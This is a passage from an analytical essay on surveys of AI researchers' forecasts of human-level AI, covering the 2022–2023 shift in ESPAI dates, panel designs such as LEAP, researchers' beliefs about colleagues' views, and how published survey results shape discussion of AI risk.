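The addition of new venues is the best-tested of the rival explanations for the change in dates between surveys, and it does not account for the change. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences, and that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The 50% dates given by participants from the original venues and those from the new venues differed by about a quarter of a year for HLMI and 6.3 years for FAOL. Because only 42% of the sample came solely from the new venues, adding them moved the HLMI date by about a tenth of a year and the FAOL date by less than three years.

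Newcomers to the field might also have brought earlier dates with them. The respondents' median time in their area was five years, so people who had arrived since the previous survey were probably a small minority. Suppose they were a fifth of the 2023 sample and that everyone else still gave HLMI by 2047 the 33% chance of the year before. To raise the average to 50%, the newcomers would have needed an average probability of

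33 + 17 / 0.2 = 118%

which is impossible.

A change in the mix of regions could also have shifted the forecast, but by no more than 11 years if the gap between Asian-educated respondents and the rest was the same as in 2023. Even a shift that large would require the sample to go from no Asian-educated researchers to only Asian-educated researchers.

Two possibilities are harder to dismiss. The first is that the questionnaire itself affected the results. AI Impacts notes that it changed the order and flow of the questions between 2022 and 2023, and question order can affect answers a good deal. Such an effect would have to raise the answers on tasks and on occupations by about the same amount, which is possible but would be something of a coincidence. The second is a change in who chose to respond. Researchers impressed by the new chatbots may have become more willing to answer a survey about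 the future of AI, while their less impressed colleagues were no more willing than before. Comparing respondents' venues or careers would not reveal this change, because enthusiasts and sceptics could be alike in both.

### Whether it was ChatGPT

So the shift was probably a real change of opinion. The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, almost four months before ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 survey opened more than ten months after it. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues list some of the developments researchers saw between the surveys: GPT-4, Google's Bard, Bing's AI chat, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, two widely signed open letters about AI safety, and the first moves towards regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. They present these as background and do not claim that ChatGPT caused the shift.

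If impressive language systems caused the change, dates for language tasks should have moved more than dates for tasks like driving trucks. The results of Yuen's test for individual milestones show whether they did. A positive number means respondents expected a shorter wait in 2023 than in 2022.

| Milestone | Years by which the wait shortened | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automating the job of AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
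| Writing a bestselling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Automating the job of surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Answering factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Automating the job of retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Folding laundry | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
| Proving publishable mathematical theorems | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Automating the job of truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
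| Working out the physical laws of a virtual world | −3.5 | −7.2 to 0.1 |

The changes are roughly what one would expect from people who had spent a year with chatbots. For the eleven tasks that mainly involve text or speech, the expected wait shortened by 2.7 years on average. For the seven game-playing tasks, it shortened by 0.8 years, which is less than the time between the surveys, so the predicted dates moved slightly later. The change was statistically significant for seven of the 32 tasks, while chance alone would produce one or two. The wait shortened for all seven of these tasks, five of which involve language.

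This grouping is rough. A longer expected wait can also shrink by more years, which may be part of the reason the forecast for the novel shortened more than those for the games. Surgery doesn't fit well either, unless respondents were thinking more about diagnosis than operating. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by general excitement about AI, which should have shortened the forecast for truck driving too.

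The answers about risk also count against an explanation based only on public attention. Both open letters warned of danger, yet the average probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the average answer to a direct question about extinction stayed at about 16%. Attention could still have affected only the dates they gave, by making it seem more normal to expect HLMI soon.

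In each survey, respondents compared progress in the first and second halves of their time in their own area of AI. The share who said that progress had been faster in the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. If researchers had seen their own work speed up greatly after ChatGPT, this figure should have risen by more than four points. The question isn't very sensitive to changes in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, because a career is much longer than that. But the small rise suggests that many respondents changed their predicted dates because of what a few companies had built rather than anything that had happened in their own laboratories.

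Language systems released between the surveys are therefore the most plausible cause of the shift, but the data do not show whether ChatGPT had more influence than the others. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT and was considerably more capable. A researcher who had already read about the models behind ChatGPT may have learned more from GPT-4, and ChatGPT may have mattered to that researcher mainly because it attracted investors and competitors. Opinion moved after ChatGPT's release, but surveys conducted every year or so cannot test whether ChatGPT was the cause.

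### Why a panel would help

A repeated cross-section mixes two kinds of change. If each group i makes up a share w of the sample and gives an average date b, and a prime marks the later survey, the change in the overall average is

Σ w′ᵢ (b′ᵢ − bᵢ) + Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ) bᵢ

The sum on the left is the part of the change that comes from people changing their minds, and the sum on the right is the part that comes from a different mix of respondents. In the venue example, all six years came from the sum on the right. Analysts can separate the two for any grouping they recorded in both rounds, such as venue or region, but not for one they didn't record, such as how much a person likes talking about AI. A panel removes the problem because the same people answer each time, so the sum on the right is zero.

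Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey included a small panel of this kind. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, 84 of the 352 people who had answered in 2016 replied, and 49 of those answered the same version of the HLMI question both times. Their aggregate date moved from 2062 to 2076. The aggregate dates from the separate cross-sections barely differed over the same three years. They were 2058 and 2060 when the team analysed both by the same method, though the 2019 cross-section used an easier definition.

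The panel had only 49 people and its shift was not statistically significant, so it can't establish that individual researchers had become more sceptical while newcomers with earlier dates kept the average steady. The two results would fit that explanation, and a cross-section would hide such a change. The people who answered again also differed from those who didn't: 14% had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't answer again. The panel ended three years before ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover the events of 2022 and 2023.

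In the same 2019 survey, the predicted date for a bestselling novel written by AI was 2034, down from 2059 in 2016. Zhang and colleagues think this may reflect advances in language models. In contrast with the later shift, the predicted date for HLMI did not change. Researchers had evidently noticed that machines were getting better at writing several years before the public did, but they had not concluded that machines would soon do everything.

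A panel also needs fewer people, provided that their answers are reasonably stable. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of σ, and a person's answers in two rounds have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average change among n panelists is

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

If σ is 30 percentage points, a panel with ρ = 0.6 needs about 226 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change at the usual level of significance. Two separate cross-sections need 564 people each. If ρ is close to zero because people make up a new answer each time, the panel also needs 564 people, but it would still show that individual answers are unstable, which cross-sections can't.

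### LEAP

Unlike ESPAI, LEAP has a panel whose members have answered questions in regular waves since the summer of 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, superforecasters, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks members of the public the same questions. Panelists write down their reasons, so when a forecast changes, an analyst can look there for an explanation.

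The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists gave dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

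The gap between ESPAI's 2047 from 2023 and the LEAP experts' 2050 from 2026 is not evidence that expectations moved back by three years. LEAP's milestone leaves out physical work and allows the machine to be more expensive than the person, so it should arrive sooner than HLMI. The respondents also differ, since ESPAI includes economists and policy researchers only if they publish at AI conferences.

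LEAP's date is also conditional. Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then estimated the year this would happen if it did. The median probability was 80%. Someone who holds both median views would put the chance of AGI at only 40% by 2050 and at 50% by about 2057.

Panelists are therefore predicting the date of an agreement among panelists, which could come some time after the machine or, if they are easily impressed, before it. This way of settling questions has also caused a problem elsewhere in LEAP. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) criticises an earlier question about whether progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each description, and the institute reported their answers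 as probabilities, though the two can differ widely. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" expects it to be a minority opinion, and may think there is no chance that progress will be rapid. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for a probability.

The institute had not asked the AGI question in an earlier wave, so LEAP can't yet show whether AGI dates have changed. It does show a change in how panelists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040. They gave this rating in both the first and eighth waves, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where 7 is the technology of a decade, 8 that of a century and 9 that of a millennium. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

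A cross-section could have found those averages, but only a panel could show that 15% of participants had raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% had lowered theirs by as much. These changes largely cancelled out, leaving a small net rise. Some of them are probably noise of the kind Converse found in voters, and the panelists' written reasons might show how much. If ESPAI's respondents behave similarly, its 13-year shift also conceals many researchers who became more sceptical after ChatGPT.

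### Slow and sudden changes of mind

The forecast dates changed little for six years and then jumped. This may be because researchers ignored the evidence until they no longer could, but the pattern doesn't prove it. Forecasters who use evidence well can also give similar dates for years and then revise them sharply when something surprises them. They should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it.

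The jump was also smaller than it seems. Raising the chance of HLMI by 2047 from 33% to 50% doubles the odds, from 1:2 to 1:1. For a single forecaster, evidence twice as likely if HLMI arrives by 2047 as if it doesn't would justify the whole revision. Fourteen months that included the release of GPT-4 could reasonably have provided evidence that strong.

The case for a delay is based on what researchers could have known earlier. OpenAI had published GPT-3, a direct ancestor of ChatGPT, in 2020, and anyone at NeurIPS could read about it. Two years later the HLMI date was still 2060. The answers about the bestselling novel suggest that researchers had taken in the progress on language by 2019 but treated it as progress on language alone. On this view, they learned little new about writing from the later systems, but seeing a single program do so many different things made "every task" seem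 less remote.

Later surveys could help to decide between these accounts. The dates should keep moving earlier if researchers had been too slow and are catching up, but should move later again if they had overreacted to a vivid product and the novelty wears off. The 2024 survey's date for mathematics is a few years later than the 2023 survey's, which is slight evidence of overreaction, but a full set of dates from the 2024 survey would be far better evidence.

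The events of 2026, including AI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem, raise the same difficulty. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. An article like this shows that some experts have changed their minds, but not how many, and a change of mind is more newsworthy than an unchanged view. The same month, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions and samples differ, so the rise may not be real, and neither figure measures when researchers expect human-level AI.

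ESPAI is poorly suited to measuring how researchers responded. Its last fieldwork was in December 2024, so a new round at the end of 2026 would show only the total change over two years of events. Publication is also slow. In October 2025, AI Impacts described the 2024 results as "coming soon", and they appeared eleven months later.

LEAP could do better with little effort, because it collected a baseline for AGI dates in April and May 2026. Asking the same people again before the end of the year would leave a window of about seven months, still long enough to contain several possible causes of a change. Repeating the question every three months would narrow the possible causes to one or two. The survey team has to start before an event that might change the answers, since nobody knows which month will need a baseline.

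AI Impacts could get a similar result from ESPAI by spreading its invitations over a year. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question within three weeks, which would be about 143 a month if spread evenly over a year. With the same assumptions as before, comparing one month with the next would usually detect a change of ten percentage points, and comparing the three months before an event with the three months after would usually detect a change of about six. A shift of 17 points would have been easy to see. If AI Impacts had done this from the summer of 2022, we could now tell whether researchers' timelines changed in December 2022, after ChatGPT, or the following spring, after GPT-4.

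Questioning a panel frequently makes it less typical of its field. People who date AGI four times a year will start to think about it, and may remember their last answer and stick to it. After a few years they will be unusually well-practised forecasters in a field where few people have thought a great deal about the timing of HLMI. Asking a small fresh sample the same question in the same month would show how far the panel's answers had diverged from those of people new to the survey.

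## What researchers believe their colleagues believe

A researcher who expects machines to match people at every task by 2040 usually has some idea of how her colleagues would react to that forecast. The reaction she expects can determine whether she mentions the forecast in a talk or builds a thesis on it. Timeline surveys record researchers' forecasts but rarely include questions about their colleagues.

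### Private dates and public climate

A second-order belief is a belief about what other people in a group believe. Suppose Ana expects HLMI by 2040 and thinks most of her colleagues expect it after 2080. Her forecast could be right even if she is wrong about her colleagues, who may also expect HLMI by 2040.

Suppose a laboratory has ten people, eight of whom privately expect HLMI by 2040. The other two are sceptics and often say so. Each of the eight has heard only the sceptics, concludes that nearly everyone agrees with them, and keeps quiet, so the other seven get the same impression. This misunderstanding can last for years without anyone lying. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance, which occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view that they wrongly think is rare.

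An anonymous survey of the laboratory would find the eight. If the survey team then emailed the result to each person separately, all ten might know it, but Ana couldn't be sure the others had opened the message, and she might still expect blank looks. If the head of the laboratory read the result aloud at lunch, everyone would hear it and see the others hear it. The result would then be common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on), and Ana could mention 2040 without wondering whether she sounded like a crank.

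The eight private dates stay the same throughout this story, so a timeline survey would report the same year before the email, after it and after the lunch. The public climate changes, since it depends on what people say and what they think others will accept. People can also move their private dates by decades while the talk at lunch stays the same. The doctoral student who told interviewers in 2025 that raising such scenarios risked ridicule was describing the climate, which an anonymous date from that student would not have recorded.

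### Philosophers and language researchers

In 2009, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers for their positions in the PhilPapers Survey, and asked in a separate metasurvey what they thought the profession's positions were. They had noticed papers making sweeping and doubtful claims about what philosophers accept. They suspected that a field's "received wisdom", the view a writer can take for granted, may rest on what most of its members think most members think. If so, a field can treat a position as the default even when most of its members reject it.

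In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI research that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT, they asked NLP researchers whether they agreed, weakly agreed, weakly disagreed or disagreed with 32 contested statements. Respondents had no neutral option, but they could answer that a statement was ill-posed or that they knew too little about it. After each group of statements, they guessed what percentage of the target group would at least weakly agree with each one, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues averaged the guesses using the middle of each band.

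The survey targeted everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in three years at the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society. Of the 480 people who finished it, 327 qualified, about 5% of the 6,323 eligible researchers. They were not a random sample, as more than a third had heard of the survey through Twitter, 73% worked in academia, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the society's members.

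The largest gap between respondents' guesses and the field's actual views concerned whether scaling up existing techniques, with resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Respondents guessed that about half of the field thought it would, but 17% did.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
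| NLP should take more from fields such as cognitive science | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and model accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

The misjudgment in these results is milder than in Ana's laboratory. The average respondent thought the field was evenly divided about scaling, but 83% of those who took a side rejected the statement. People in the majority who shared that impression would not have felt alone, but they might have spent a page of a paper arguing for something most of their readers already accepted. Michael and colleagues list this among the harms of misjudging a field's opinion, along with young researchers avoiding a topic they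 consider important because they think reviewers won't value it.

All the average guesses in the table lie between 47% and 65%, although the true figures range from 17% to 88%. Respondents with no idea what their colleagues think may have chosen the middle band, and Michael et al. acknowledge that this could explain part of the pattern. These respondents would have no belief about their colleagues' views, rather than a false one, much as some of Converse's voters had no opinion to report. Choosing the middle band can't fully explain the scaling result, because guesses about scaling varied widely. Greater confidence didn't mean greater accuracy. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident.

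The self-selected sample is a fairly weak objection. For the respondents to be right that 47% of the whole target group believed in scaling, the 95% who did not take part would have had to agree at a rate of almost 49%, nearly three times the rate among those who did. On learning from other fields, 68% of respondents from industry agreed, which was less than among academics but still more than people had guessed for the field as a whole.

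Researchers judge what their colleagues believe mostly by their work. A researcher who sees few interdisciplinary papers will conclude that few colleagues care about other fields. Michael and colleagues suggest that many do care but don't know how to get useful results that way. If so, the guess of 53% was wrong about how colleagues would answer a survey but may have been a reasonable estimate of what they would do. Michael and colleagues also think that some respondents answered as much out of loyalty to a camp as out of belief.

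The survey didn't ask about dates, but it did ask about AGI, which respondents could define for themselves. 58% agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% that recent large models were significant steps towards it. Respondents guessed that their colleagues would be similarly divided, and Michael and colleagues call AGI a known controversy. The accuracy of these guesses is not very impressive, because anyone who guesses near 50% will be about right when the field is evenly split. Researchers have presumably changed their minds about much of this since ChatGPT, which would make the percentages out of date, but asking researchers to predict their colleagues' answers would work as well today.

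### The 2016 question about the typical researcher

The first ESPAI round came close to asking researchers what their colleagues believed about timelines. It asked how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, with the options "not much", "a moderate amount" and "a lot". Grace reported in 2017 that more than half chose "not much", and observed that researchers did not seem to know how much their predictions varied. In the same survey, respondents educated in Asia and those educated in North America gave dates 44 years apart.

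The answers do not strictly contradict the dates, because more than half of a group can be close to its middle if the rest are very far out. "Not much" is also vague. A respondent who expects HLMI in 70 years when the median is 40 might still say that he differs "not much" from the typical researcher. He may know the median and regard 30 years as a small difference on such an uncertain subject, or he may believe that the typical researcher would also say 70. His answer doesn't show which, because he was not asked what date he thought the typical researcher would give.

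Still, the finding is some evidence against pluralistic ignorance about timelines in 2016. Researchers who privately held early dates and thought they were alone would presumably have said that they disagreed "a lot". Most respondents instead seem to have assumed that others thought as they did, a mistake psychologists call false consensus. People who rarely discuss a subject could easily make this mistake because nobody has contradicted them, and most of the 2016 respondents had not thought a lot about HLMI's timing.

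Grace also pointed out that concern about AI risk seemed to have become mainstream among researchers in 2017, but nobody could tell from voiced opinion alone whether the concern was widely shared or limited to a vocal minority. Her survey could resolve this for risk because researchers answered it privately.

### How a question about a panel became a forecast

In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, panelists predicted how the panel would judge AI progress at the end of 2030. They estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each of three scenarios as "best matching the general level of AI progress". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate one,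 it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days. In the rapid one, no human freelance programmer can outperform it, and automated researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to have the panel vote on the scenarios in December 2030 and compare the forecasts with the result. The question's resolution criteria label this vote "ground truth", the same label used for a published benchmark score in another question. The question itself therefore already treats a panel's opinion as a fact about AI.

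The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The 23% then took on several meanings.

| Where the figure appeared | What 23% described |
|---|---|
| Question to panelists | Share of panelists who will choose "rapid" as the best match |
| Footnote in the report of November 2025 | Probability that panelists will choose "rapid" |
| Main text of that report | Chance that the world will most closely mirror the rapid scenario |
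| Press coverage | Chance that rapid progress on the technology leaders' timeline will happen |
| Report after correction | Share of panelists who will say that "rapid" is the closest match |

The press version, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, leaves out both the panel and the words "most closely". Those words matter because one of the three scenarios has to be the closest even if none of them comes true.

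To see what the main text got wrong, let p be a forecaster's probability that progress will in fact be rapid. Let a be the share of the panel that she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share that she expects to choose it if it isn't. The share she should expect overall is

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Murphy and colleagues score estimates of this kind by squared error, which rewards a forecaster for reporting exactly this average. The question collects s, and the report printed it as p. The two are equal if the whole panel will recognise rapid progress when it happens and nobody will see it when it doesn't (a = 100%, b = 0%). Otherwise they can be far apart, as three invented forecasters show:

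| | Chance of rapid progress (p) | Panel choosing "rapid" if it happens (a) | Panel choosing "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Expected share (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Carla | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Dev | 35% | 60% | 3% | 23% |

All three answer 23%. The report's reading is right for Carla, more than four times too high for Ben, and much too low for Dev. Nobody can calculate the probability from the answer, because LEAP did not collect a and b.

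Perfect agreement in 2030 about which of the three scenarios fits best is also unlikely, since people already disagreed widely about one of them in 2025. Yarrow Bouchard's critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, describes even the slow scenario as AGI or close to it. Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

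Bouchard compared the question with asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Almost all of them will say so or almost none will, so Bouchard argued that someone who considers an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%, the most likely share. The average share is 51%, which is the better answer under squared error. For an event as unambiguous as an eruption, the average share equals the probability, so the report's reading would have been fine. But the wording of LEAP's question doesn't specify whether to report the average or the most likely share, so two people with identical beliefs could answer 51% and 100%.

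Murphy at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, provided that the words "best matching" were restored. He argued that a future vote lets the institute score answers and reward accuracy, and that crowds tend to judge well. Both points are reasonable, but the second doesn't show that the answers are probabilities. If a forecaster expects a panel to reach the right verdict by 60% to 40%, she will answer 60%, however certain she is about the verdict.

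By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This wording matches the question, but the question came with more than two pages of scenarios, and even the report's footnote had misdescribed it, so some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. They couldn't have spotted the mistake from the format, because probabilities and vote shares both add up to 100%. Murphy and colleagues had already dropped a question about AI in schools because forecasters interpreted it in opposing ways.

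In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) reused these scenarios but asked participants for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match. This removes most of the problem. Ben expects "rapid" to win the vote only if progress really is rapid, so his answer falls from 23% to 5%, the probability he himself gives to rapid progress. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0% on average and superforecasters gave it 12.6%, well below the 23% from LEAP's experts. We would expect this gap if many panelists had reasoned like Ben, but the samples differ too much to attribute it to the wording.

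Even so, Karger and colleagues present the results as the probability that a scenario will most closely describe the real world, which again leaves out the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute does the same with LEAP's spring 2026 question about when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. Its text explains the question correctly, but the heading gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050". A panel's verdict is a sensible substitute when the outcome can't be measured directly, but a reader who wants to know about AI then has to trust the panelists of 2030 or 2050 as well as today's forecasters.

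### What second-order questions would add

LEAP's question mixes what panelists expect of AI with what they expect of one another. A timeline survey could separate the two by asking respondents for their own dates and, immediately afterward, about their colleagues' present opinions. For example, ESPAI could include the question "What year do you think the median respondent to this survey will give for a 50% chance of HLMI?"

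If researchers say little in public about early dates, asking them to guess their colleagues' dates would help explain why. If the median respondent gives 2045 but guesses that colleagues would say 2075, pluralistic ignorance is a likely reason. If respondents assume that colleagues share their own date, whether it is 2030 or 2080, the field has the false consensus that the 2016 answers suggest, and its members may be surprised when they start to compare dates. If the guesses are accurate, researchers must be keeping quiet for some other reason, such as a dislike of speculation or worries about funding.

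Repeating the question would show whether researchers' own views and their guesses about colleagues' views change together. Between 2022 and 2023, the aggregate date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and nobody knows whether researchers noticed that their colleagues' views had changed too. A panel that surveyed the same researchers each time could also show which changes first. If panelists revise their guesses about colleagues and later bring their own dates into line, conformity is a plausible cause. They are more likely to be responding to the technology if their own dates change first.

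Unlike a forecast of HLMI, a guess about other respondents' answers can be scored on the day the survey closes. The survey team could pay respondents for accurate guesses and learn within weeks which of them know their colleagues' views best. Those respondents would not necessarily be better at predicting AI, but they would be useful sources on the views of the many researchers who never answer surveys.

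A sample of 400 people, a fraction of ESPAI's usual sample, would be enough. If their guesses had a standard deviation of 25 years, the average would have a standard error of 1.25 years.

Earlier attempts suggest that respondents should predict their colleagues' answers as a year or an exact percentage, because wide bands make it too easy to choose the middle. The milestone and format should match those used for their own forecasts. Otherwise, the decades between the HLMI and FAOL dates could be mistaken for researchers misjudging their colleagues' views. The question should also specify the group and the time, since "the typical AI researcher" could be a doctoral student in Beijing or a team leader in San Francisco.

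Many respondents will have thought even less about when their colleagues expect human-level AI than about when they expect it themselves. An "I have no idea" option would let the survey team count them. If half of the respondents chose it, the average guess of the other half would be weak evidence of the climate of opinion, and so many people choosing it would suggest that researchers seldom discuss the subject.

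## How published surveys change what can be discussed

Once a survey team publishes its results, researchers no longer have to guess what their colleagues think. The results can show that a view is not eccentric, which makes it less risky to voice. A survey can therefore change what researchers discuss even if its dates are useless as forecasts.

### The cost of speaking

Suppose a researcher would like to bring up the possibility of HLMI by 2040 over lunch. The conversation is worth 6 to her, on some scale of her own, and it costs her 10 if the colleague opposite thinks the idea silly. If she believes that a share s of her colleagues take the idea seriously, her expected gain from speaking is

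6 − 10 × (1 − s)

At s = 10% this is −3, so she keeps quiet. If a survey persuades her that half of her colleagues take the idea seriously, the value rises to +1 and she speaks, even though she has learned nothing new about machines.

Grace makes a related argument about existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently end its control over its own future. She argues that the answers refute the idea of an unworried field, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* she concludes that the concern deserves serious investigation. She is mainly describing what the public should infer, but a worried researcher can also learn from the same answers that others in the field share the concern.

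Another way to make the point is to list names, as Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* does, with each person's credentials. The entry for David McAllester gives his professorship, his hundred or so publications, his influence on the chess computer Deep Blue, and his belief that machines will inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves. Such a list refutes the claim that nobody in the field holds these views, but a sceptic can reply that any large field has a few distinguished people with odd opinions. A survey can answer that objection because it measures what share of respondents hold a view. Campaigners now use both lists and surveys. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* opens with the 2022 ESPAI result that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and follows it with comments from prominent scientists.

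Grace told Pillay that without the surveys people might have been "more wrong" about what AI researchers think, because the five loudest voices on Twitter give quite a different picture. A team at University College London (UCL) that ran its own survey of researchers made the same argument, complaining that a few powerful people were drowning out a wide range of views (Tech Brew, 2025). Both teams think surveys can correct for this, but they disagree about what to ask.

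An experiment on a very different subject provides good evidence that published opinion changes behaviour. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most of the young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. The economists told a random half of the men the true figure. Those men were more willing than the others to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied for jobs. There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI researchers, though AI Impacts could run one by sending its survey results to a random half of a sample and later checking who had raised the subject in talks or papers.

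Correcting a false impression of a field's opinion can also silence people, because accurate news makes common views easier to voice and rare ones harder, whichever of them is correct. Michael and colleagues found that language researchers thought 47% of their colleagues believed scaling could solve practically any important problem, when only 17% did. By the formula for the lunch conversation, for a believer in scaling who read this, raising the subject went from an expected gain of 0.7 to an expected loss of 2.3. Within months OpenAI released ChatGPT, which owed a great deal to scaling. That didn't prove the believers right about every problem, but a young researcher who had dropped the subject because of the survey would have done so at a bad time.

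### What follows when many researchers hold a view

People who learn that many researchers hold a view may conclude that it is acceptable to discuss, worth investigating, or true. The survey results support some of these conclusions much more strongly than others.

To make a view fit for discussion, a survey only has to show that more than a handful of people hold it. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of ESPAI respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The lower figure, applied to all 2,778 respondents, gives about 1,056 people. Now assume the worst about non-response, that none of the other 15,681 people with working email addresses would have agreed. The share is still

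1,056 / 18,459 ≈ 5.7%

or about one researcher in eighteen. On the opposite assumption, that all of them would have agreed, it is 91%. So the answers can't establish that this much concern is the majority view, but they do establish that it extends well beyond a few eccentrics.

Early dates pass a similar test. Respondents gave an average probability of 50% for HLMI by 2047. Let f be the share of them who gave at least 25%. Nobody can go above 100%, and everyone else gave less than 25%, so the average is at most

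f + 0.25 × (1 − f)

f must be at least a third for this to reach 50%, or about 570 of the 1,714 people who answered. A student who wants to write about the consequences of HLMI in the 2040s can point to several hundred published researchers who would not find the premise absurd.

Even so, a researcher with strong evidence for a view that nobody else holds should be free to discuss it too. The survey removes one bad reason for dismissing an idea unheard, namely that no serious person believes it.

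The number of researchers who hold a belief isn't enough to show that someone should investigate it. Plenty of widely held beliefs aren't worth a grant, because little depends on them or because nobody knows how to study them. Grace's argument works for extinction because so much is at stake that even weak evidence can justify an inquiry, and an inquiry doesn't commit anyone to a policy. But research on different risks draws on the same money and people. More than half of the 2023 respondents also thought that AI-driven misinformation deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Anyone who cites the survey as a reason to study extinction has to accept it as a reason to study misinformation too, and the survey doesn't show how to divide a budget between them.

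The hardest step is inferring that a belief is true because it is common. That inference depends on how much the respondents know about the future, which nobody has been able to measure. Applying it to the whole questionnaire also leads to absurd results. The 2023 answers would then mean that machines will probably be able to do every task by 2047 but probably won't be able to do every job until 2116. Someone who treats the median 5% chance of extinction as established should also treat it as established that good outcomes from HLMI are more likely than bad ones, since 68% of respondents thought so.

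### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

A 2016 dispute in MIT Technology Review concerned these inferences. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected to news coverage of the dangers described in *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. He complained that Bostrom's main source of data on when human-level AI would arrive was surveys of researchers' opinions, but he also conducted such a survey to refute him.

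Etzioni polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title the society gives to distinguished researchers. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, a response rate of 41%.

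| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and found that 92.5% of the Fellows thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. He concluded that it was beyond the foreseeable horizon and that the experts did not see it as a threat. He also argued that gloomy predictions leave out the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents.

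Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that Bostrom's book was influential because it explains why superintelligence could turn out very badly and why people should start working on the problem well in advance, and that Etzioni had ignored this. Bostrom's case doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon.

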